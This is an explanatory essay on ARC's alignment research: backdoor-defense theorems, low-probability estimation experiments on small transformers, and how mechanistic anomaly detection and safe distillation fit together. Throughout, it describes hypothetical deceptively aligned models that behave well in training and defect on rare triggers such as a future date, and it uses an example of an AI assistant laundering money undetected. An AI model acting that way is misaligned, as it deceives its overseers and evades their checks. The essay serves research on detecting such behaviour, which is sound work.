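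If one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The attacker can change the output on a single input out of $2^n$, and a polynomial-time defender will do only negligibly better than a coin flip. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites circuits so that if two circuits behave identically, no polynomial-time observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build one from well-studied assumptions.

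The attack starts from a pseudorandom function, a circuit with a secret key $K$ whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If the function is puncturable, the attacker can make a punctured key that computes it correctly everywhere except at $x^*$ and reveals nothing about the output there. The original $f$ is an obfuscated circuit containing $K$, while the backdoored $f^*$ is an obfuscated circuit containing the punctured key and, for the input $x^*$, the opposite of $f$'s output.

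The defender cannot tell $f$ from $f^*$ because neither can be distinguished from a third circuit, which contains the damaged key and the correct bit. The third circuit behaves exactly like $f$, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from $f^*$ only in the stored bit, and both the correct bit and its opposite look random to someone who has only the damaged key. A defender who could tell $f$ from $f^*$ would therefore have to break either the obfuscation or the pseudorandom function.

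A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, because the VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits is only polynomial in $n$ and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-n}$. The circuit contains enough information to identify the trigger, but extracting that information takes too long.

### Decision trees and mechanistic defenses

Decision trees can take much less computation to defend than to learn. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random and the tree has polynomially many leaves, the defender only has to follow the given input to its leaf and reject the input if the leaf is too deep.

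A fraction $2^{-k}$ of inputs reach a given leaf at depth $k$. In a tree with $s$ leaves, the defender calls a leaf deep if at most a fraction $\delta/s$ of inputs reach it. The deep leaves receive at most a fraction $\delta$ of inputs in total, so a clean pair rarely raises an alarm. Suppose $x^*$ reached a shallow leaf in both $f$ and $f^*$. More than a fraction $(\delta/s)^2$ of inputs would reach the same two leaves, and the functions would disagree on all of them. The rules forbid this if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $(\delta/s)^2$, so $x^*$ must reach a deep leaf in at least one of the functions. That function is probably $f^*$, because the attacker chose $f$ before the trigger was picked at random. With 1,000 leaves and $\delta=1\%$, the defender rejects inputs that reach a leaf at depth 17 or more, and the guarantee covers any $\varepsilon$ below one in ten billion.

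This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and requires no examples, while any learner needs many. The defender could already defend these trees in polynomial time by learning them, since known algorithms can do so by querying inputs of their choice, and the defender can answer those queries by running the tree. The new result is a faster defense, and its proof depends on the uniform distribution.

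Christiano and colleagues call the depth check a mechanistic defense because it uses how the function computed its answer. They had few other examples, and one found by Thomas Read suggests that such defenses will not always be so simple. Consider the formulas

$$f=x_nx_{n-1},\qquad f^*=x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}\ \vee\ x_nx_{n-1},$$

where a product means AND and $\vee$ means OR. They disagree only when $x_n$ is 0 and every other bit is 1. Written this way, $f^*$ contains a long product that is almost never 1, and its value on the trigger looks suspicious. But Read found an equivalent way of writing $f^*$ in which every gate receives every possible pair of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A detector that checks each gate for unusual inputs would see nothing strange on the trigger. It might have to rewrite the formula first.

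### What carries over to deceptive alignment

In the analogy, $D$ is the training distribution, $f$ is a model that cooperates everywhere, $f^*$ is a deceptively aligned model, and $x^*$ is an input on which $f^*$ defects. The run-time setting fits the analogy well because operators can monitor a model in use. In both the game and real deception, good behavior on ordinary inputs reveals little about the trigger.

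ARC argued that the condition on $\varepsilon$ is realistic. If the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model that defected on much more than $1/d$ of its training inputs would do so often enough for training to remove the behavior. Deception that survives training should therefore be rare enough for an unlimited defender to catch.

The analogy is weakest where the game restricts the attacker. The game draws the backdoor trigger at random, but a deceptive model's own reasoning determines when it defects. It could wait for something that random sampling would practically never produce, such as the factors of the very large number RSA-2048. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an unrestricted adversary always wins, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

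ARC did not expect the voting defense to work after this change. It works by resampling until the random trigger disappears, which ARC described as "exploiting the flaw in our analogy". Training new models on the old one's behavior could also recreate the conditions that produced deception. Other methods that favor "normal" functions have a similar weakness, because deceptive reasoning may be general enough for them to favor it too. A mechanistic defense has a better chance, because if it could recognize the computation by which a model concludes that training is over, the origin of that computation would not matter.

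The negative result transfers less directly, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. But ARC thought a trained network could plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense, since most networks remain largely opaque to researchers who try to reverse-engineer them. In ARC's overview of its research, the defender's task corresponds to telling two mechanisms apart, which mechanistic anomaly detection requires. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can do this for every circuit given only the finished circuit. A detector that meets ARC's worst-case standard therefore needs information beyond the circuit itself.

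### Watching the training process

The attack on circuits suggests that developers may find that information in the training process. A defender who knew the full key $K$ could calculate the correct output for any input and compare it with the circuit's. The attacker has to keep the key secret, but developers can record everything that happens while they train a model. In an October 2024 talk, Hilton suggested examining the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor gets in.

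ARC had hoped since 2022 to learn explanations alongside a model, mainly because this seemed a practical way to search for them. Obfuscation gave it a stronger reason. Winer argues in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. This is why ARC's full plan starts with a record of training, and one version of its 2025 research goal relies on such a record. Whenever the model learned a fact, the fact would also go into the estimator's advice. If the model later used unfamiliar chemistry in a harmful plan, the estimator could use the same chemistry to calculate the risk.

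There is less evidence for this remedy than for the obstacle. Knowing $K$ defeats one attack, but nobody has proved that a record of training is enough in general. A complete record could also be as hard to interpret as the weights. ARC proposed studying a version of the game in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation. It also suggested limiting the attacker's computing power, requiring that $f$ come from training on a dataset, or letting the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition requiring a lot of computation to check.

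### The paper as learning theory

The theorems do not depend on whether deceptive alignment ever occurs. The conference version appeared in 2025 at Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, and its main finding, that efficient defense is easier than efficient learning for some classes and impossible for others, is useful even to people with no interest in ARC's plan. The paper is much less useful in practice. A bank whose fraud model is a decision tree could run the depth check with very little computation, but the proof assumes that inputs are uniformly random bits, which bank transactions are not.

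Other theorists studied related problems. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) removes backdoors without detecting them. One of its defenders only has to produce a label that is accurate on average, and can do so efficiently for functions that are close to linear or polynomial. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) uses a game with a fixed distribution in which the attacker may choose the inputs. In ARC's game, the attacker chooses the distribution but not the trigger, so neither game is harder in every respect.

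*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows how much ARC's attacker gains by writing the function directly. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those labels installs the backdoor, then it also learns the rule that defines the triggers, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. Poisoned labels cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack success and the defender's recovery rose together when the secret key was a single position in the input. Both stayed at chance when recovering the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

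This makes it less likely that poisoned labels alone could produce a backdoor like ARC's obfuscated circuit. It does not cover deceptive alignment, where no training label specifies when to defect and the defender may have no examples of the trigger until the model has done harm.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a more natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Their candidate was polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth. This class is not efficiently learnable if computing discrete cube roots, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. They left open whether it is efficiently defendable.

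## 2024: Estimating the probability of very rare outputs

Low probability estimation (LPE) is the problem of estimating, before a model is deployed, how often it would produce a specified output over a distribution of inputs, even when that output is too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. In the backdoor game, by contrast, a defender judges one input at a time while the model is in use. In 2024 ARC published a case for working on LPE and then its first empirical paper, which tested several methods on small language models.

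### Why ARC wanted the number

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives three reasons for wanting such an estimate: models are used heavily, their inputs can change, and they may be deceptively aligned. In the October talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) illustrated deceptive alignment with a model that, like the one Filan described, tracks the date and misbehaves only once it concludes that the year is 2032.

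To catch this by running the model, testers need a document that the model will treat as proof that 2032 has arrived. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles probably wouldn't work, because a capable model would detect other details that don't fit.

With a good estimator, the testers would only need a distribution that contains a convincing document somewhere. They don't know who will be president in 2032, so they can fill in the name at random, along with other details they can't predict. The model would classify nearly all the resulting documents as fake. But suppose the estimator finds that the bad behavior follows if three neurons, each of which checks one detail, all fire at once. It can then estimate the probability of that event without finding text that would make any of them fire, and the developers can select against models for which the probability is too high.

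ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a more extreme example, in which a catastrophe detector flags an output if it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. If a separate feature of the network controls each direction, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the presumption of independence implies a probability of $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$ that all 20 are active, which is too small for random sampling to find such an input in practice.

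ARC thought that even rough estimates would be useful. A catastrophic plan is complicated, so a harmless model would hardly ever produce one by accident. A deceptive model produces one whenever it wrongly concludes that it has a real opportunity. This may happen very rarely, but it should still happen far more often than in the harmless model, so even a quite inaccurate estimator could distinguish the two.

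The estimate could also serve as a training target if it is a differentiable function of the model's weights, because gradient descent could then reduce it. Minimizing an estimate based on a search for bad inputs is essentially adversarial training. An estimate based on the network's internals could provide a training signal even when such a search finds nothing.

The usefulness of LPE depends heavily on the choice of input distribution. A member of Hilton's audience asked why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be informative about an adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same difficulty, since testers must always think of plausible situations, but he was not sure this was a good answer. Both LPE and adversarial training would fail against a trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048. A former ARC researcher later included this problem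 in a broader argument against LPE as a route to worst-case safety.

Computational complexity is another obstacle, since accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient function is at least NP-hard. ARC hoped to do well enough without solving the general problem. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with $C$ clauses of three variables each. A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the simplest estimate is $(7/8)^C$. This is correct on average for formulas picked at random, but it could be far too low if training selected a formula that is unusually easy to satisfy. In that case, the missing information was available during training, which is computationally feasible. This gave ARC another reason to build up its estimate alongside the model.

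### An experiment with known answers

Wu and Hilton set up a version of the problem in which they could check the estimates. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, each trained on web text and computer code. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score called a logit. In this experiment the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input. The "catastrophe" is the model outputting a particular token $t$, such as "tree".

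The experiments used eight input distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another random English words, and a third fragments of Python code ending in a colon. A fourth produces a phrase such as "He screamed:" followed by a jumble of capital letters and punctuation. Apart from any fixed text, each position is drawn independently, so even the English inputs are not sentences.

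Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method had a computing budget equivalent to about $2^{16}=65{,}536$ runs of the model. Ordinary sampling on this budget has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of producing a token with probability $10^{-9}$ even once.

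Wu and Hilton needed an error measure that would treat a tenfold mistake about $10^{-9}$ as seriously as a tenfold mistake about $10^{-5}$. They chose the Itakura–Saito loss. If $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

$$r-\ln r-1.$$

A perfect estimate has $r=1$ and a loss of 0. An estimate that is ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7. This asymmetry suits a safety test, where underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it.

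An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every estimate $x$ to $ax^c+b$ before scoring it. They chose the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimize the loss, using the true probabilities of the other tokens. After this adjustment, ordinary sampling did about as well as always guessing the best constant. Someone estimating a real risk could not make the adjustment, because the true probabilities would be unknown.

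### Searching for inputs and correcting for the search

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]$ is 1 if the model outputs $t$ and 0 otherwise.

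Suppose the model outputs "tree" only when the last two input tokens are both "oak", and each position is "oak" with probability 1/1,000. The true probability of "tree" is one in a million. If $q$ raises the chance of "oak" to 1/2 in each position, a quarter of the samples produce "tree". Each of these samples has a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or four millionths, so the weighted average is one in a million.

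But the search can miss other inputs that produce the same output. Suppose "elm elm" also produces "tree" and is just as common as "oak oak" under $p$. The true probability is now two in a million. Because $q$ concentrates on "oak", "elm elm" is even rarer under $q$ than under $p$, so 65,536 samples will almost certainly not include it, and the estimate will be about half what it should be. As Hilton explained, a good $q$ makes all the inputs that produce the output more common, in a representative way. Adversarial training is different because an attacker may need only one such input.

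Wu and Hilton tried two versions of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) continues to draw each position separately but changes the odds. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at position $i$ raises the logit of $t$ on average. If this score is $s_i(x_i)$, the new probabilities are

$$q_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the search favors helpful tokens. At a low $T$, the search finds the target more often but is more likely to concentrate on one way of reaching it.

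ITGIS works poorly when tokens matter only in combination. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token is helpful on its own. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead, using the target's actual logit $M_t(x)$:

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

Drawing from this distribution directly is impractical, so MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change according to a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in the proportions given by $q$. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that jailbreak language models.

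### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a probability distribution to the internal activations or logits, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would output $t$. It does not need an input that produces $t$.

The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), uses a single number, the target's logit minus the highest logit. Suppose this margin averages $-12$ over the sample, with a standard deviation of 2. The model outputs the target when the margin reaches 0, which is six standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution has about $10^{-9}$ of its probability beyond that point, so GLD gives that as its estimate, even though nothing in the sample came close to producing the target.

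This calculation is very sensitive to the shape of the distribution. If the true standard deviation is 2.2 instead of 2, the threshold is only about 5.5 standard deviations away and the probability is about 25 times higher. The margin may also depart from a bell curve that far from its average, and typical samples provide little evidence about whether it does. Hilton said that when the team modeled the logits as normally distributed, the main body of the distribution did not predict the tails well.

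The team found that the useful part of its normal model was the ability to split the activations into two pieces. This led to Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which drops the bell curve and keeps the split:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations just before the step that turns them into logits.
2. Change coordinates so that the recorded numbers are uncorrelated and equally spread out.
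3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the model output $t$.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part $a$ along that vector's direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Pair every $a$ with every $b$, and calculate the share of pairs that would make the model output $t$.

With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion pairs, the same as the number of runs Wu and Hilton used to find the true probabilities. Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts are unusually large. If two inputs in the sample have a large enough $a$ and two others have a large enough $b$, no input in the sample produces the target, but four pairs combine a large enough $a$ with a large enough $b$. The estimate is then four in 4.3 billion, or a little under one in a billion.

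For any given $b$, the values of $a$ that give the target the highest logit form a single interval. QLD can therefore sort the $a$ values once and, for each $b$, look up how many fall inside its interval, rather than checking every pair. This makes the running time roughly proportional to $n$ instead of $n^2$.

QLD pairs parts from different inputs, which is a presumption of independence. The two parts are uncorrelated by construction, and QLD assumes they have no other relation. If the inputs that make $a$ large never make $b$ large, QLD will count pairs that no input could produce.

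### The result and what it counts against

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD, which did barely better than guessing the best constant. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models, and MHIS did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the larger models being less linear and more sensitive to combinations of tokens. The losses also varied widely between input distributions.

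The result was disappointing for ARC because QLD was the method closest to its theory. ARC had hoped that presuming independence in a network's internals would work better than searching for bad inputs, but it did worse in the first direct comparison. The comparison may even have overstated QLD's relative performance, since ARC did not test stronger samplers. It named Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo and adaptive multilevel splitting as candidates, but said it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

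QLD is far from a heuristic argument about a network. Asked how QLD counts as a method that looks inside the model, Hilton acknowledged that it uses only the final hidden layer, and that the distinction between it and the importance samplers is "a little bit arbitrary" because they use gradients. Like EleutherAI's detectors, QLD relies on measured activations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against QLD than against the theory.

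ARC had considered methods that go through every layer. One describes a layer's activations as a sum of features, each with its own independently random strength, and uses these to calculate the next layer's features. Because the calculation does not depend on samples, it could in principle account for events that no sample contains. But ARC planned to choose the features that best describe the layer overall, and that criterion gives no reason to keep a feature that matters only in catastrophes. Finding a better criterion was a major open question.

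ARC also saw a problem with using any probability distribution over activations. Suppose a function on $N$ inputs has a 50% chance of always returning 0 and a 50% chance of returning 1 on a single input, and nobody can efficiently tell which. A reasonable estimate of how often it returns 1 is $1/(2N)$. An estimator that allows only activations that some real input could produce can't give this answer, because it has to return 0 unless it has found the special input. An estimator that also allows impossible activations can give this answer, but a network that checks its own consistency could then make its estimates wrong. ARC concluded that estimates should probably come from summary statistics, such as averages and covariances, which need not fit any single distribution.

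The experiment also left out the cases where ARC expected a search to fail. One example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, so importance sampling returns zero. But treating the code as random easily gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$. The small transformers don't deliberately hide the inputs that lead to a target token, so the benchmark reproduces the rarity of a deceptive model's failures but not the difficulty of finding them.

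The single-token setup is also unrealistic because a developer worried about one token could simply block it, and the harmful behaviors people care about usually involve long outputs. ARC pointed out that the formal definition is broader than it may seem. For example, it covers "the model writes buggy code" if that is defined as GPT-4 ending its answer with "YES" when given the code and a fixed prompt. The experiments did not include an event like this.

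Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, reported a more encouraging result on a different problem, training a small recurrent network to do a simple algorithmic task. A small change to a classifier's weights usually doesn't change whether its answer to a given sample is right, so developers normally train on a smoother substitute for accuracy, the cross-entropy loss. Wu instead deduced an estimate of accuracy over the whole input distribution and trained the network to raise it. This often produced a more accurate network than cross-entropy did. The result supports ARC's idea of training on a deduced estimate, but only for a toy network and the probability of an event that isn't rare.

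### Later work on the benchmark

The experiment left a clearly defined problem, public code, and baselines for others to try to beat. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models, distributions and true probabilities, and its results change how the original ranking looks.

Parulekar and Liu objected to the adjustment $ax^c+b$ because it uses the answers that the methods are supposed to estimate. It also hides a serious weakness of importance sampling, which often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The constant $b$ turns those zeros into reasonable guesses. They replaced the adjustment with a family of losses that stay finite at zero and have a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also found and fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its estimates.

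The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions when underestimates and overestimates are penalized about equally. Lower is better. The last column shows results for their new method, GA-AMLS.

| Model | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |

QLD now beats both importance samplers on every model. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily than overestimates, roughly as in the Itakura–Saito loss, QLD also beats GA-AMLS, because it tends to overestimate. The size of its lead over importance sampling depends on the penalty chosen for an estimate of zero, so the exact ratios don't mean much. The bug fix and the new scoring both favor QLD. But anyone estimating a real risk would have to use the raw estimates, and for that purpose QLD looks considerably better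 than it did in 2024. The original ranking is still informative about how well each method's estimates track the truth after calibration.

GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting) breaks one very rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations and calculates how far the target's logit is below the highest competing logit in each. It keeps the 40% with the smallest gaps, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy at random without letting its gap grow past the cutoff. It repeats this until the target has the highest logit, then multiplies the fractions kept in each round to estimate the event's probability. At 40% a round, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

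The random moves follow a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to real activations, and the results depend heavily on its tails. In a check on the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs, a normal distribution made 92% of the estimates at least a thousand times too low. A distribution with heavier tails reduced this to 8%, and one with even heavier tails reduced it to about zero. The method also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible input.

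The "true" probabilities are also uncertain. For a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$, the 4.3 billion runs would contain about four examples, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest examples, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD, though it still did better on the rarest of the remaining tokens.

These results somewhat support ARC's preference for working with activations over searching for inputs. They support heuristic arguments less, because GA-AMLS fits its distribution to measured activations without explaining how the network produces them.

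Other groups have studied rare outputs in more realistic settings, mostly by improving the search. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt when it samples its answers at random. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. This takes far fewer samples than running the original model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also work with full answers, using a random walk that favors unusual ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues instead measure how likely each query in a small test set is to produce a bad answer, then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to forecast the worst cases among many more queries.

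These methods can help a developer who has no interest in ARC's theory, but only if the developer can produce or observe something close to the bad behavior. ARC still had theoretical reasons to expect that methods using a model's internals would eventually do better. According to Hilton, it responded to the language model results by "going back to basics" and studying networks even simpler than a one-layer transformer. This work produced tail estimates for random networks in 2026.

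## December 2024: How the subproblems were meant to add up

By late 2024 ARC had published work on estimators, anomalies, backdoors and rare outputs. An outsider could easily miss how these fit together, which Hilton explained that October in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an interactive diagram with a commentary. It was still ARC's public account of its plan at the end of the year.

### From the goal down to explanations

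Intent alignment, the problem of designing AI systems that try to do what their operators want, is at the top of the diagram. ARC was looking for "scalable alignment", meaning algorithms that are more likely to keep working as AI improves.

This goal has two subproblems. The first is alignment robustness, which means that a system keeps trying to do what its operators want even on inputs unlike those in its training. Deceptive alignment is the standard example of a failure. The second is ELK, which could support robustness. If a model reported its beliefs honestly, operators could check whether those beliefs are consistent with its actions being helpful. ELK could also improve training by giving the reward function information that the model has and human raters lack.

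At the bottom is a single box, heuristic explanations, which a computer would find and use automatically.

Two tasks connect the explanations to the problems above them:

- Low probability estimation (LPE) would help with robustness. Developers could select models for which they can find no explanation of why the model would ever behave catastrophically, even hypothetically.
- "Mechanism distinction" would help with ELK by showing when an abnormal mechanism has produced a model's report. ARC considered mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) the most promising way to do this. Safe distillation, in which a slow trusted model supplies the right answers, was a variant.

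An example from Christiano and colleagues illustrates how one estimator could serve all these purposes. An AI financial assistant normally scores well because it makes good investments, but on one input it scores well by laundering money in a way its training signal does not detect. For MAD, the estimator would check whether the reasons for the assistant's usual success also explain its high score on this input. For LPE, it would estimate how often the assistant would launder money across a distribution of clients. For safe distillation, it would predict what a slower, trusted adviser would have done for this client.

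MAD could help with both ELK and robustness, since the same test might also catch a deceptive model. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests a connection between LPE and the vault. Even a skilled tamperer might get caught once in a trillion attempts. If developers could estimate that tiny probability and train the vault's AI to reduce it, the AI might learn to defend its sensors without any examples of sophisticated tampering.

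Hilton also matched ARC's publications to the diagram. Most papers fit within a single box, but the backdoor paper is an analogy for the whole path from heuristic explanations through mechanism distinction to alignment robustness.

### When one solution is enough

An arrow in the diagram means that solving one problem should help to solve another. ARC calls the links conjunctive when a problem requires solutions to all its subproblems, and disjunctive when a solution to any one is enough. The arrows aren't labeled by type, but ARC's descriptions make the type clear for most of them.

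The 2022 plan for MAD in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* needed a definition of explanations, a way to find them, and a test of whether an explanation accounts for a given output. By contrast, David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, recalls in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) that ARC wanted explanations good enough for either LPE or MAD, "preferably both".

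| Problem | Subproblems | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | Defining them; finding them | All needed |
| MAD | Heuristic explanations; checking whether they apply to a given output | All needed |
| Mechanism distinction | MAD; safe distillation | Either is enough, but safe distillation also needs a formal specification of the right answer |
| Alignment robustness | LPE; MAD | Either could be enough |
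| Scalable alignment | Alignment robustness; ELK | Not settled |

The last link is unclear because the two problems overlap. Robustness keeps an aligned model aligned on new inputs, but the model must first have learned the right goal. ELK might help with both.

Hilton's commentary also lists seven smaller subproblems of heuristic explanations. Five of them look like requirements:

- A search for good explanations needs a measure of quality, such as surprise accounting.
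- The search has to concentrate on behavior that could lead to catastrophe, since explaining everything a model does would probably be too hard. ARC calls this capacity allocation.
- The way the search finds explanations must not systematically bias the resulting estimates.
- For the method to work in the worst case, every possible behavior must have an explanation, which is the no-coincidence principle.
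- Explanations must cope with empirical regularities, which nothing inside the network can explain further. ARC thought these could arise even in a formally defined system, and gave the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess as an example.

The other two, choosing a form for explanations and identifying formal properties they should satisfy, are parts of the search for a definition.

The type of link makes a large difference to what a single solution is worth. Take some invented numbers. Suppose ARC has a 50% chance of defining explanations and a 40% chance of learning how to find them. Suppose also that, once it has explanations, it has a 30% chance of making LPE work and a 20% chance of making MAD work, and that either would complete the plan. If the four chances are independent, the plan succeeds with probability

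$$0.5\times 0.4\times(1-0.7\times 0.8)=0.088.$$

The next table shows how this changes as ARC learns more.

| What ARC learns | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8.8% |
| How to define explanations | 17.6% |
| How to define and find them | 44% |
| How to get LPE from explanations | 20% |
| How to get both LPE and MAD from explanations | 20% |
| That LPE is impossible | 4% |
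| That finding explanations is impossible | 0% |

The plan can't succeed unless ARC has a way to find explanations. A definition doubles the chance of success, but it doesn't help the plan if ARC then can't find the explanations. The plan could still succeed without LPE. If LPE works, MAD doesn't raise the chance of success any further, although it would still be useful in case of a mistake about LPE.

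The calculation makes the favorable assumption that LPE and MAD are independent. Both rely on the same kind of explanation, so they may fail for the same reason. If MAD could work only in cases where LPE also worked, the chance of at least one working would be 30% instead of 44%, and the total would fall to 6%.

### A catastrophe detector too slow for everyday use

ARC made progress on parts of the plan by assuming that another part was already in place. In its work on low probability estimation (LPE), it assumed that there is a catastrophe detector $C$ with a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, and that some useful model $M$ almost never triggers it. Developers can run $C$ while they train $M$, but running it on every output afterward would take too many resources.

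The slowness is essential. If $C$ were reliable and as fast as $M$, operators could simply check every output and block the dangerous ones, so, as Matolcsi points out, assuming such a detector would assume away the whole problem. (Even a fast filter might not be safe in an emergency, when blocking an action could itself be catastrophic.)

Suppose one check takes 1,000 times as much computation as producing the answer it examines. Checking every answer would multiply the service's total computation by about 1,000. Checking one answer in 100,000 would add only 1%, but it would miss any particular catastrophic answer 99,999 times in 100,000.

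With this assumption, ARC no longer has to define a catastrophe. If $C$ is also a neural network, developers can combine it with $M$ into one larger network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The probability that this network outputs 1 on a given distribution is a mathematical quantity with an exact value. But that value may still be too small to measure by sampling, and $M$ may still be deceptive.

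ARC hoped the detector would also help with capacity allocation. An algorithm could start from $C$'s output, work backward to the parts of $M$ that affect it, and ignore the rest. However, Matolcsi writes that ARC had no actual plan for doing this.

Explaining $M$ and $C$ together could also make it cheaper to check individual outputs. After $M$ has processed an input $x^*$, the estimator would calculate

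$$G\big(C(M(x^*))\mid \Pi,\ \text{computational trace of } M \text{ on } x^*\big),$$

where the trace is a record of $M$'s internal calculations. This predicts $C$'s verdict without running $C$. The same explanation could therefore supply both an overall risk estimate before deployment and a warning about a particular output later.

ARC thought that someone might build such a detector from a weaker, trusted model. According to Matolcsi, however, ARC mainly used the assumption to learn from an easier problem, and hoped to manage later without a reliable $C$. Most of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last six months there relied on the assumption. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, whose list of ingredients replaced the map in 2026, still allows the standard of good behavior to be slow and impractical to compute.

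ARC's proposed method for making an imperfect detector more reliable relied on MAD. An action may look harmless because it is harmless or because $M$ chose it to look that way, and ARC hoped MAD could distinguish the two cases. If no detector were good enough without this help, LPE would depend on MAD instead of being an alternative to it. In the invented calculation, the plan's chance of success would then fall from 8.8% to 4%.

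### Safe distillation

MAD requires deciding what counts as an anomaly, and a catastrophe detector does not directly solve that problem. ARC often avoided it by assuming that a slow trusted model could supply the right answer.

In October 2024, ARC described a setup with two networks, $f$ (fast) and $s$ (slow), which have learned the same task and behave similarly on the training distribution $D$. The developers trust $s$ to behave well on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't trust $f$. This situation might arise in iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for repeatedly training a fast model to imitate a slower and more careful system. Given a new input $x^*$, the developers want to know $s(x^*)$ without running $s$.

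The first step is to find arguments $\Pi$ that explain why the two networks agree in training, so that the estimate

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\lVert f(x)-s(x)\rVert^2\big]\mid\Pi\big)$$

is low. The developers then run $f$ on the new input and use its internal calculations to estimate the slow model's answer:

$$G\big(s(x^*)\mid\Pi,\ \text{computational trace of } f \text{ on } x^*\big).$$

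This estimate should be close to $f(x^*)$ if the reason for the agreement still holds. Otherwise the two may differ, and a difference would be a warning about $f$.

For example, suppose $s$ multiplies whole numbers by repeated addition, while $f$ uses long multiplication. But $f$ also checks the date, and after a certain day it outputs 0 instead of the product. The two agree throughout training because that day has not arrived. The explanation $\Pi$ therefore has two parts: long multiplication gives the same result as repeated addition, and the date check never triggers.

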